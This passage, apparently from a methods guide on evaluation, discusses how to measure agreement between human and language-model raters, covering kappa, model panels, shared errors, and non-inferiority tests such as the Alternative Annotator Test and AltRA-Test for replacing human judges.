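GPT-5.4 alone would therefore have given the same verdict as the panel on about 98% of the claims, at roughly a third of the cost. The other two models rarely change its verdict, although the leave-one-out ties make each model look important. The team needed all three models, at least on a sample, to discover that GPT-5.4 was in the middle. Only a comparison with people could show whether that middle position is the right one.

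A panel of models may not beat its best member. In the psychosis study, Reese and colleagues compared three models with the consensus of their two human raters. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. By contrast, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), an early paper on panels of models, found that its panel agreed with people better overall than any single model it tested.

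A majority vote corrects a mistake only when the other raters do not make the same one. The product rule from the five-rater example gives a rough check for shared mistakes:

| Pair | Kappa expected from independent mistakes | Actual kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini and Qwen** | 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51 | 0.70 |
| **Gemini and Kimi** | 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42 | 0.51 |
| **Qwen and Kimi** | 0.68 × 0.56 = 0.38 | 0.58 |

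Each pair of models agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. On evenly split items, a jury with these accuracies and independent mistakes would have had a kappa of about 0.85. Some items were probably difficult for all three models. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion.

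A less drastic option is to keep every rater but give less weight to those who agree poorly with the rest. Apartsin and Aperstein added three broken raters to a panel of four models. One gave random scores, one always gave the same score, and one tended to score good answers low. The correlation between the panel's unweighted average and a benchmark's own scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126. Weighting each rater by agreement with the panel raised it to 0.228.

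This method fails if many raters share the same error. When five bad raters with a common bias joined four good ones, the bad raters received all the weight and reversed the panel's ranking. The same can happen when similar models outnumber people. Even in the five-rater example, weighting by mean kappa would raise the two models' share of the vote from 40% to 45%, partly because they agree with each other.

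### Why selection inflates the reported kappa

A kappa measured on a limited number of items depends partly on luck, so choosing the raters with the highest kappas also favours the lucky ones. Suppose a team tests ten models on 100 evenly split answers, and each model agrees with a person 80% of the time in the long run. Every model then has a true kappa of 0.60, and each observed kappa has a standard error of 0.08. The highest of the ten observed kappas will be about 0.72 on average. If the team keeps that model and reports 0.72, its kappa on new answers will probably be closer to 0.60.

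The effect is smaller when the team drops one rater from a small group, but it doesn't disappear. If five raters are each right 85% of the time on 100 evenly split answers, their true pairwise kappa is 0.49. Dropping the rater who comes last would raise the group's average kappa by about 0.03, even though that rater is as good as the others.

Measuring agreement on new items solves this problem because the luck that helped a rater get selected does not carry over. If there are no new items, the team can select raters using half of the existing items and measure their agreement on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The same retention rule should be used both times, even if it selects different raters.

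*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applies the same principle to the selection of items. Choosing items on which people disagree lowers their measured agreement, which makes a model look better by comparison. For one task, the paper therefore sorted the items by how much one group of human raters disagreed on them, and measured human agreement with a separate group. It repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first group. It also put a person in the model's place to see how large a gap the method would produce for a human rater.

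Choosing raters because they agree also makes their kappa a biased estimate of agreement among qualified people, and fresh items cannot remove that bias. After H3 leaves, the two remaining people may have a kappa of 0.62 on every future batch, but another expert might not agree with them as well. To find out, the team has to recruit one without selecting for agreement.

### When dropping a human rater is defensible

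The best reasons for dropping a person are independent of agreement with the group, such as failing items with known answers, rating duplicate items differently or finishing too quickly to have read the items. If someone merely reversed the scale, the team can correct the ratings once that person confirms the mistake.

Very low agreement can also justify dropping a rater if the rule was set before scoring and the result is not borderline. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* set a rule before scoring began that any rater whose scores showed essentially no rank correlation with the others' would be replaced. One rater's correlations with the other three were 0.01, −0.05 and −0.01, while those three had correlations with each other between 0.72 and 0.92. The researchers decided to replace this rater before comparing the language models,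 so they could not have done it to favour one of them.

The rule had no numerical cut-off, which would have been a problem if the correlations had been around 0.3. The researchers published the exact values so readers could judge the decision. They also brought in a replacement and stated that the final intraclass correlation of 0.79 describes agreement among the concordant raters only.

The case for removing H3 is much weaker, because H3's kappas of 0.33 to 0.38 are well above zero and strictness alone could explain them. The team should compare H3's pass rate with the others' and read the disputed answers before it considers removal. If H3 is careless and retraining does not help, the team can replace H3 with someone equally qualified, which keeps three people in the group and preserves the human–human baseline.

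Whether or not the team drops a rater, it should publish the original table of pairs and the evaluation's main results with and without that rater. The decision matters little if the same chatbot comes first either way. If the winner changes, readers need to know that the result depends on whose judgment the team chose to count.

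## Testing whether a model can take a human rater's place

Papers often justify using a model rater by noting that its kappa with people is close to the people's kappa with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, these were 0.71 and 0.76, respectively. Whether that is close enough depends on how large a drop in agreement the team will accept and how precisely it has measured the difference.

### Why "close" is not a test

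Suppose that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two such kappas runs from −0.13 to 0.03. The interval includes zero, so the team could report "no significant difference", but it also includes a loss of 0.13. With a quarter of the items, the interval would be about twice as wide, from −0.21 to 0.11. A non-significant difference is a poor reason to replace a human rater, because a smaller study is more likely to produce one.

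Medical researchers often used to make the mistake of claiming equivalence because an ordinary test for a difference gave a non-significant result. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence, and 59 of them based the claim on such a result.

In a non-inferiority test, the team first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and assumes at the outset that the model is worse than people by at least that much. The model passes only if the data rule this out, so the lower end of the interval for the difference has to be above minus the margin. With a margin of 0.10, the interval from −0.13 to 0.03 fails. If the team found the same difference with four times as many items, the interval would run from about −0.09 to −0.01 and the model would pass.

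That narrower interval is entirely below zero, so the model is clearly worse than people, but it still counts as non-inferior. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* warns that very large drug trials can produce this result, which is why the margin needs to be chosen carefully.

An equivalence test is stricter, because the whole interval has to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. A model that agreed with people much better than they agree with each other would therefore fail it. Drug companies use this test to show that a generic drug matches the original.

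The European Medicines Agency's guideline says that the choice of margin needs both clinical and statistical reasons and that no rule covers every situation. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* gives an upper limit: the margin should be smaller than the standard treatment's proven advantage over a placebo. For raters, the equivalent of a placebo is a set of random ratings. If replacing a person with random ratings lowers the group's agreement by only 0.05, a margin of 0.10 would let random ratings pass.

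### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a non-inferiority test for model raters ("annotator" is another word for rater). They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same rating as the model, and the share who gave the same rating as the person left out. (For numerical scores, the test compares the sizes of their errors instead.)
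3. Count the items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the model's share of items is greater than the person's share minus the margin.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several related tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

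Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model matches the other raters better on 12, the person left out matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. The model does at least as well as the person on 82% of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. With a margin of 0.20, the p-value is 0.006 and the model "wins", even though the person did better. With a margin of 0.10, the p-value is 0.23 and the model doesn't win.

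Calderon and colleagues also rank models by averaging each model's share over all the people. That average needs to appear next to the people's own, because a model's 82% can seem impressive to a reader who doesn't know that the people averaged 88%.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.10 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money and effort. This makes the test most lenient where mistakes may do the most harm. Researchers can justify other values, and a team whose experts look for dangerous answers has good reason to choose a smaller margin. The choice usually decides the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on their ten datasets, nearly all the models passed at margins above 0.30 and nearly all failed at margins below 0.05.

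With basic prompts and the suggested margins, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, according to the published figures. The six models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All six passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on MT-Bench or on the quality of summaries. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

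The test uses raw agreement, so a model can do well on skewed ratings by giving the common score to almost everything. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, while most models gave it to only about 30%. Mistral, a small model, also gave mostly top scores. It had the best average on the test's measure for the whole dataset, although its correlation with human scores was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare ratings.

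They also prove that, for categorical ratings, a model that always gives the majority's rating gets the highest possible average. A model therefore scores lower for being right where most human raters are wrong.

A pass means less when the people agree poorly. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a model passed against all three people on 58 items, but the people's average kappa was only 0.29. For such cases, Calderon and colleagues advise a small margin and more items. A pass on its own shows only that the model is not worse than the people by more than the margin. *From Directions to Regions* says that a pass on another task shows the model to be "statistically indistinguishable" from people, and that description fits because the model's ratings there matched every person's exactly.

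The test also needs each person to rate at least 30 items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, too few to test the model against any one of them. The paper instead reported the average share, which describes the model's performance but doesn't test it.

### The Statistical Turing Test

The swaps described in the previous section can also be the basis of a formal test, and radiologists already use tests of this kind. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* compared how often readers agreed when both used the standard set of scans and when one used a shorter set. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used a similar index to test whether software could replace experts in judging bone age from X-rays.

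*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to model raters. Its Statistical Turing Test computes Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected coefficient for groups, before and after replacing each person in turn with the model. It repeats this on bootstrap samples of the items and runs an equivalence test on the average change. The equivalence margin is a chosen fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who rated the same items.

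They tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on the truth of political statements:

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha, people only** | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| **Alpha, one person replaced by the model** | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| **Alpha, one person replaced by random ratings** | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| **Average margin** | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| **Result for the model** | pass (p = 0.004) | fail (p = 0.155) |

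The model failed on the political statements, although alpha barely changed. He and colleagues attribute the failure to small margins and high variability, and suggest that fact-checking is harder for a model to imitate than taste in films.

The figures don't support any conclusion about fact-checking. The group had 43 people, so replacing one affects only about 5% of the pairs, and even random ratings lowered alpha by 0.008. The average margin was four times that, which breaks the placebo rule. The margin also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030, so in some runs it was probably close to zero and almost nothing could pass.

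Another problem is that the p-values can shrink when the computer draws more bootstrap samples, even though nobody has rated another item. This happens because the formula treats every sample as a new observation. On the film ratings, He and colleagues found that p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose, and they took this as a sign of stability.

Equivalence is also the wrong standard for many teams. Suppose alpha is 0.60 for the human raters and rises to 0.66 when the model replaces one of them, and the equivalence margin is 0.04. The model fails the equivalence test because it raised agreement by more than the margin. That is the right result if the team is studying how people differ, since the model would hide some of the variation. But if the team wants one dependable rating for each answer, it would reject a model that may be better than the person it replaces.

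### AltRA-Test

*AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026, combines the swap with a non-inferiority test. Its authors include all three creators of the Alternative Annotator Test. It needs at least three human ratings for each item, but it doesn't matter who gave them, so it works when hundreds of people rate a few items each. The algorithm is:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each item drawn, pick k of its human ratings at random. The default is k = 3.
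3. Make a copy of this human panel and replace one rating, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Compute alpha for all the human panels together and for all the mixed panels together.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 a few hundred times and sort the results. The model passes if the 5% quantile, the value that only 5% of the results fall below, is greater than zero.

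The margin grows with the people's own disagreement:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha)

The default for c is 0.1. With three raters and a human alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56, which means disagreement may rise by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44.

The mixed alpha understates how far the model can fall behind, because one of the three pairs in each mixed panel still consists of two people. If the model uses each category as often as people do, then:

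mixed alpha = (human alpha + 2 × model–human alpha) / 3

A mixed alpha of 0.56 therefore means an alpha of 0.54 between the model and people, compared with 0.60 among the people. Random ratings with the same distribution would lower the mixed alpha to 0.20, a third of the human value. The factor 3 / k keeps the standard the same for larger panels. With ten raters, the margin shrinks to 0.012, but the model still needs an alpha of 0.54 with people.

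If we treat the kappas in *EUDAIMONIA* as alphas, the human raters' agreement of 0.76 means the model needs at least about 0.72, and it had 0.71. If those are the true values, the model falls just short, and collecting more ratings would only make us more certain that it does.

The quantile in step 6 accounts for sampling error. Suppose the human alpha is 0.60 and the mixed alpha is 0.61, so the average result after adding the margin is 0.05. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 5% quantile is about 0.017 and the model passes. With a quarter of the items, the standard deviation would be about 0.04 and the quantile −0.016, so the same model would fail. A failure can therefore mean that the model is worse or that the study was too small.

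| | Alternative Annotator Test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it tests** | Is the model no worse than at least half of the people? | Does agreement stay the same? | Is the model no worse than a typical person? |
| **Agreement measure** | Raw agreement, for categories | Alpha | Alpha by default |
| **Human ratings needed** | Three people with at least 30 items each | Two groups who rate the same items | Three for each item, from anyone |
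| **Margin** | 0.10 to 0.20, by type of rater | A fraction of the gap between two human groups | 10% more disagreement |
| **Model that raises agreement** | Can pass | Fails if the rise exceeds the margin | Can pass |

All three are better founded than the z-score rule of *Judge's Verdict*, which has no margin and ignores the sampling of items.

### How well AltRA-Test works

The test was first tried on simulated ratings, where the correct answers were known and the model could be made more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, it passed 98% of the models that were better than the people and about 1% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the better models. For two-category ratings, such as pass or fail, it passed only 82% of the better models, even with 200 items.

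The low pass rate for worse models depends partly on the number of items. In one simulated case, people gave the correct label 60% of the time and otherwise picked at random, while the model gave the correct label 50% of the time and otherwise picked at random. The model passed in 8% of runs. By the formula above, its agreement with people was 0.30, compared with 0.36 among the people. The margin allows agreement as low as 0.26, so with enough items this model would pass almost every time.

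In the same simulations, AltRA-Test passed more good models than the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test, at any given rate of mistaken passes up to 5%. The researchers who developed AltRA-Test ran this comparison themselves and used the same simulations to choose its default of c = 0.1. Other researchers have yet to repeat the comparison with their own simulations.

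Results on real ratings are less clear, because without correct answers nobody can tell which test is right. On nine datasets that suited both tests, AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They passed 44 and 42 models respectively, so the kappa between the two tests is only 0.44. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the older test passed none.

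The main experiment covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. In 49 of those 71, the mixed panel agreed better than the people alone. In four other cases, agreement was at least as high with the model, but the model failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

If each model uses the prompt that worked best for it on each dataset, the number of passes rises to 95 (47%). This figure is probably too high, because choosing prompts by their results favours those that did well by chance, as it does with raters. The proof that the test limits mistaken passes also assumes that the prompt was fixed beforehand. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83 cases (41%).

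Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of how lonely a writer sounded, where the people's alpha was 0.90. None passed on the persuasiveness of arguments either, where the people's alpha was 0.31. Random ratings with the people's distribution would give a mixed alpha of about 0.10 there, and six of the eleven models did no better than that with the reasoning prompt. Some of them may have scored low only because they used the scale differently from people. Adding five examples to a basic prompt raised the mixed alpha for GPT-5.6 Terra from 0.18 to 0.27, which suggests that part of the problem was fixable.

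One dataset, of small photographs to classify, did have correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, but people were right 94% of the time on these photographs, and most rating tasks are less clear-cut.

About 100 items were often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111. A team should plan for more if its ratings are pass/fail or if it wants to show equivalence. The paper's equivalence version of the test uses a slightly wider margin. When a model was exactly as accurate as the people, it passed this version only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

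### What the people have to agree on first

The margin formula shows why AltRA-Test is limited to a human alpha of at least 0.2. Replacing a person with random ratings lowers the alpha of a three-person panel by two thirds, while the margin is a tenth of the people's disagreement. Below a human alpha of about 0.13, the margin exceeds the drop, so random ratings count as non-inferior. In simulations with a human alpha below 0.05, a random model passed in 62% to 92% of runs.

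All seven audio models passed with at least one prompt on a speech-quality dataset where the human alpha was only 0.05. Those passes show that the models would do little harm to the group's agreement, because the human raters hardly agreed to begin with.

None of these tests can detect errors that the model shares with people, because they all use human ratings as the reference. If the people and the model both prefer longer answers regardless of quality, replacing a person with the model won't lower agreement and may raise it.

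### Testing within groups of raters

A large group of raters can also outvote a small one. AltRA-Test simulated two groups with different views of the correct rating. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated, even if the model made fewer random mistakes than the people did.

The group-wise variant runs the test separately for each group, using only that group's human ratings. The human alpha and the margin then come from the same group, and the model has to be no worse than a typical member of it. Each group needs at least three ratings per item, on about 100 items.

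Four models passed this test on DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, when all the raters were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

All of these failures were narrow, and a model had to pass 13 tests. If it had a 90% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass them all only 25% of the time. The failures are a good reason to collect more ratings from Latinx raters and read the conversations on which they and the models disagreed, but they are weak evidence that the models misjudge what this group considers unsafe. A team that cares about particular groups should name them before it runs the test, which keeps the number of tests down and shows where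 it needs more raters.

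## When raters agree for the wrong reasons

Suppose two models mark 100 answers, half of them sound and half faulty. Both pass every sound answer and the same 20 faulty ones, which are long and confidently written. They agree on all 100 answers, so their kappa is 1, but each is wrong about 20 of them.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for a mistake that both raters make for the same reason. A high kappa is evidence that the raters agree for some reason other than chance, which could be the quality of the answers or a shared error.

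### How raters come to share a mistake

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can learn the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in a test set. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those questions, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. This pair was an extreme case, but other models also often gave the same wrong answers, and more accurate models did so more often.

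Raters can also agree because they share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose two models choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. In 50 pairs one answer is clearly better, equally often the first or the second, and both models choose it. The other 50 pairs are close. If each model settles the close pairs by coin toss, they agree on about 75 of the 100 pairs and kappa is about 0.50. If both always choose the first answer in a close pair, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1, even though their verdicts are no better.

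A shared misreading of an instruction has the same effect. Suppose raters must judge whether an answer "cites a source", and the rubric's writers meant a source that supports the claim. Raters who all accept any link will agree almost perfectly without checking whether it supports the claim. Training can make this worse, because a trainer who misunderstands the rubric will teach everyone the same mistake.

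### Measuring shared mistakes

A team that knows the correct ratings can mark each rating right or wrong and check whether raters' mistakes fall on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which is kappa computed on these right/wrong marks. Its chance term is the agreement expected from the raters' accuracy alone:

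chance agreement = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)

On pass/fail items, two raters agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so error consistency and ordinary kappa use the same observed agreement and differ only in the chance term. The two 90%-accurate raters from the section on skewed ratings made independent mistakes. Their ordinary kappa was 0.64 on evenly split items, but their error consistency is 0. The two models that passed the same 20 faulty answers score 1 on both measures.

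Goel and colleagues used a refined version of this measure and found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also had nine models grade other models' exam answers without an answer key. Every grader favoured models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. The bias also appeared between models from different families, so using a grader from another company does not necessarily remove it.

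How often two raters accept the same false claim depends on their error rates as well as the overlap between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give this formula:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each rater accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each rater accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, 8.8% of false claims get past both, compared with 4% if their mistakes were independent. If two stronger models each accept 5% but ρ is 0.5, 2.6% get past both. The stronger pair makes far fewer shared mistakes, but its second model misses 53% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 44% in the weaker pair.

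The formula also helps explain why mixing model families may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

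### How many votes a panel is worth

Shared mistakes also limit what a team gains by adding raters:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging the ratings of n raters divides their random variance by n if the raters' mistakes are independent. If the mistakes are correlated, averaging divides the variance by a smaller number, called the number of effective votes. This number cannot exceed 1 / ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the raters' mistakes, however many raters the team adds.

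*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%.

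All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a wrong unanimous verdict would have been extremely rare. Some items were ambiguous, but that does not explain the whole result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Comparing this with the estimate for nine models favours people, because their panels were larger and their votes came from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer.

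### Agreement about web pages that did not win

An A/B test shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which version does better, for instance by producing more sales. The result does not depend on any rater's opinion. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) gave models screenshots of both versions and asked which had won.

| Raters | Kappa with each other | Kappa with real outcomes |
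|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.74 | 0.21 and 0.18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash with two different prompts** | 0.88 | 0.21 and 0.18 |
| **Fifteen human experts** | 0.53 | −0.03 |

The model comparisons used about 160 tests each, and the experts judged a separate set of 50. In both cases the raters agreed with one another much more than with the outcomes. A majority vote of the experts was right on 24 of the 50 tests, about what chance would give. Dooskin attributes this to experts and models sharing the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. In one test, for example, the model unanimously preferred an interactive introduction to the plain sign-up page that had won.

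Each model verdict combined 16 votes from repeated runs of one model, and the correlation between votes ranged from 0.34 to 0.51, depending on the model and prompt. The number of effective votes was therefore between:

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.34) = 2.6 and 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.51) = 1.9

The Spearman–Brown formula, from the section on which raters to keep, uses the same correlations to give the average of 16 votes a reliability of 0.89 to 0.94. The panel therefore gives nearly the same verdict each time, even though most of its votes add little. In a later run, the model repeated all 31 unanimous verdicts that Dooskin could compare with an earlier one. This is good evidence that the model's opinion is stable, but not that it is right.

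Dooskin computed ρ from votes, whereas Kohli computed it from mistakes. Using votes is reasonable for Dooskin's data because the votes had so little connection with the outcomes, but it would be misleading for accurate raters. Sixteen raters who were always right would have a ρ of 1 and count as a single vote.

The paper also reports that the model agreed more with test results that were not statistically significant than with those that were, and treats this as a sign that the model shares beliefs with the people who compiled the results. This evidence is weak because kappa was 0.14 for all the tests and 0.11 for the significant ones, a difference well within sampling error. The experts' results support the same idea better.

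Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of prediction, and outsiders cannot check the confidential test data. But the main result is more credible because it makes the product look bad. Both models came from Google, so the study does not measure how much models from different companies agree on this task.

### One reading of the Thai bar exam

In the A/B tests, the raters shared a belief, but the outcomes contradicted it. In the Thai bar exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the models instead took the same side of a question that the official grading rules leave open.

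The three examiners and 26 models all worked from the exam question, the grading rules, the official answer and the candidate's essay. No rater saw another rater's scores. The 15 essays came from five candidates, who each answered three questions. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro for closer study before they collected any scores.

| Krippendorff's alpha | All 15 answers | Without the three contested answers |
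|---|---|---|
| **Three examiners** | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| **Three main models** | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The models' advantage came almost entirely from three answers that omitted the decisive section of the law. Examiner A scored these answers 1 or 2, while Examiners B and C scored them 6 to 8. Both the low and the high scores have some basis in the grading rules, which allow at most 1 point for a correct answer with "unusable" reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with "good" reasoning.

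All three main models detected the missing section each time and gave scores between 5.5 and 7. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the contested answers and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's scores, averaging 2.3, though it gave one of the three answers a 5.5.

Teams often choose a model rater by how well it agrees with the average human score. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that this would filter out any model that shared A's reading. A calculation from their published scores supports this. Suppose two models match the examiners' average exactly on the 12 uncontested answers. On the other three, the first model gives A's scores and the second gives the average of B's and C's. The first model's correlation with the examiners' average is 0.79 and the second's is 0.89, so the team would choose the second. A model that gave each contested answer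 about 5 would do better still, although no examiner thought any of them deserved a 5.

The filter may not work this way. A's 15 scores correlate with the average at 0.89, slightly higher than B's 0.87. A's scores vary most, so they influence the average most.

The study is small, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the main models. The interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, only just excludes zero. These intervals also assume that the 15 answers are independent, although they came from five candidates answering the same three questions. All three contested answers have the same omission on the same question, so they are evidence of only one ambiguity.

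We can safely conclude that this gap in the rules split these examiners and that nearly all the models leaned towards B and C. We can't conclude that models generally miss minority readings, or even that A's reading is a minority one. When one of three examiners holds a view, the share of all examiners who hold it could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

### Noise or information?

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise. They assume that every item has a correct rating, that raters sometimes miss it, and that averaging or better training will bring the ratings closer to it. This view fits mistakes such as overlooking a paragraph or pressing the wrong key. Others treat disagreement as information about the items or the raters, because it may mean that the instructions are unclear or that people differ in what they value.

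Most sets of ratings contain both kinds of disagreement, and a team can partly separate them. Careless mistakes are scattered across items, and raters often correct them when they rate the same item again. A difference in interpretation recurs on similar items, and the rater can give a reason for it. Examiner A's low scores look like a difference in interpretation, and averaging them with the others produces a score that represents neither interpretation.

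*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items that have more than one defensible rating. Raters usually have to pick one option, even if they think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable. A model and a person may then disagree only because they break the tie differently.

This can lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose that 60 of 100 chatbot replies have one defensible rating and the other 40 have two. When people have to choose a single rating, they call all 40 toxic. Model A rates the 60 clear replies correctly and calls the other 40 "not toxic", so it agrees with people on 60 replies. Model B calls the 40 toxic but gets 20 of the clear replies wrong, so it agrees with people on 80. The usual comparison favours B, even though B made 20 real mistakes and A made none.

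Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for when both options apply. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, they found that model raters chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the fuller ratings.

A team still has to decide what to do with the doubtful items. If its policy is to remove any reply that someone could reasonably call toxic, model A is a poor choice because it would leave up 40 such replies. The instructions should state the policy so that human and model raters apply the same one.

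### Checks that agreement cannot replace

The simplest check for position bias is to show each pair of answers in both orders. In the earlier example of 50 close pairs, the models that always chose the first answer would reverse all 50 verdicts. Repeating the pairs in the same order would miss the bias. Norman and colleagues found that a small Qwen model was highly repeatable but also strongly biased by position. Dooskin's team found that its model favoured the second image, and the team balanced the order of the screenshots. The models still agreed with each other far more than with the outcomes, so position bias was not the only thing they shared.

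**Opposite claims.** Gorbett and colleagues ask models separately about two claims that cannot both be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share a mistake. This check needs no answer key, but it misses the mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

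Planting errors in true statements measures shared mistakes more directly, because the correct answers are known. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models whether each statement was factual. When a number was wrong, all three models accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. When a name was wrong, they did so 18 times as often.

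Multiples like these are hard to interpret without the actual rates. If three models each accept 10% of false statements and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of false statements would get past all three, and 18 times that is only 1.8%. When Zhou and Lin gave the models a trusted reference for each statement, no false statement got past all three. This was a best case, since a real search may not find the right reference. Planted faults can also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so a good result for one kind of fault is weak evidence about another.

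**Outside outcomes.** Sales, later diagnoses and court decisions do not depend on the raters' opinions, but they can still be unreliable. In Dooskin's data, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests whose results were not statistically significant, so some of them were probably no better than the other version.

**Estimated error rates.** Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 for estimating raters' accuracy without known answers. It works as follows:

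1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the correct rating of each item.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each rating when the correct one is a pass and when it is a fail.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a pass, which gives more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method can improve on a majority vote when some raters are careless. But it assumes that, among items with the same correct rating, raters make mistakes independently of one another. This is often false for models, as it appeared to be for M1 and M2 in the five-rater example.

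Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time, and three models always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time. The models always form the majority, so the method starts by treating them as perfect. It then estimates that the people are right only 62% of the time, and further rounds do not change this.

Known answers would correct the error rates, but the method would still count the models' single judgment three times. If passes and fails are equally common, and both people fail an answer that the models pass, the method would put the probability that the answer deserves to fail at 56% instead of the correct 87%.

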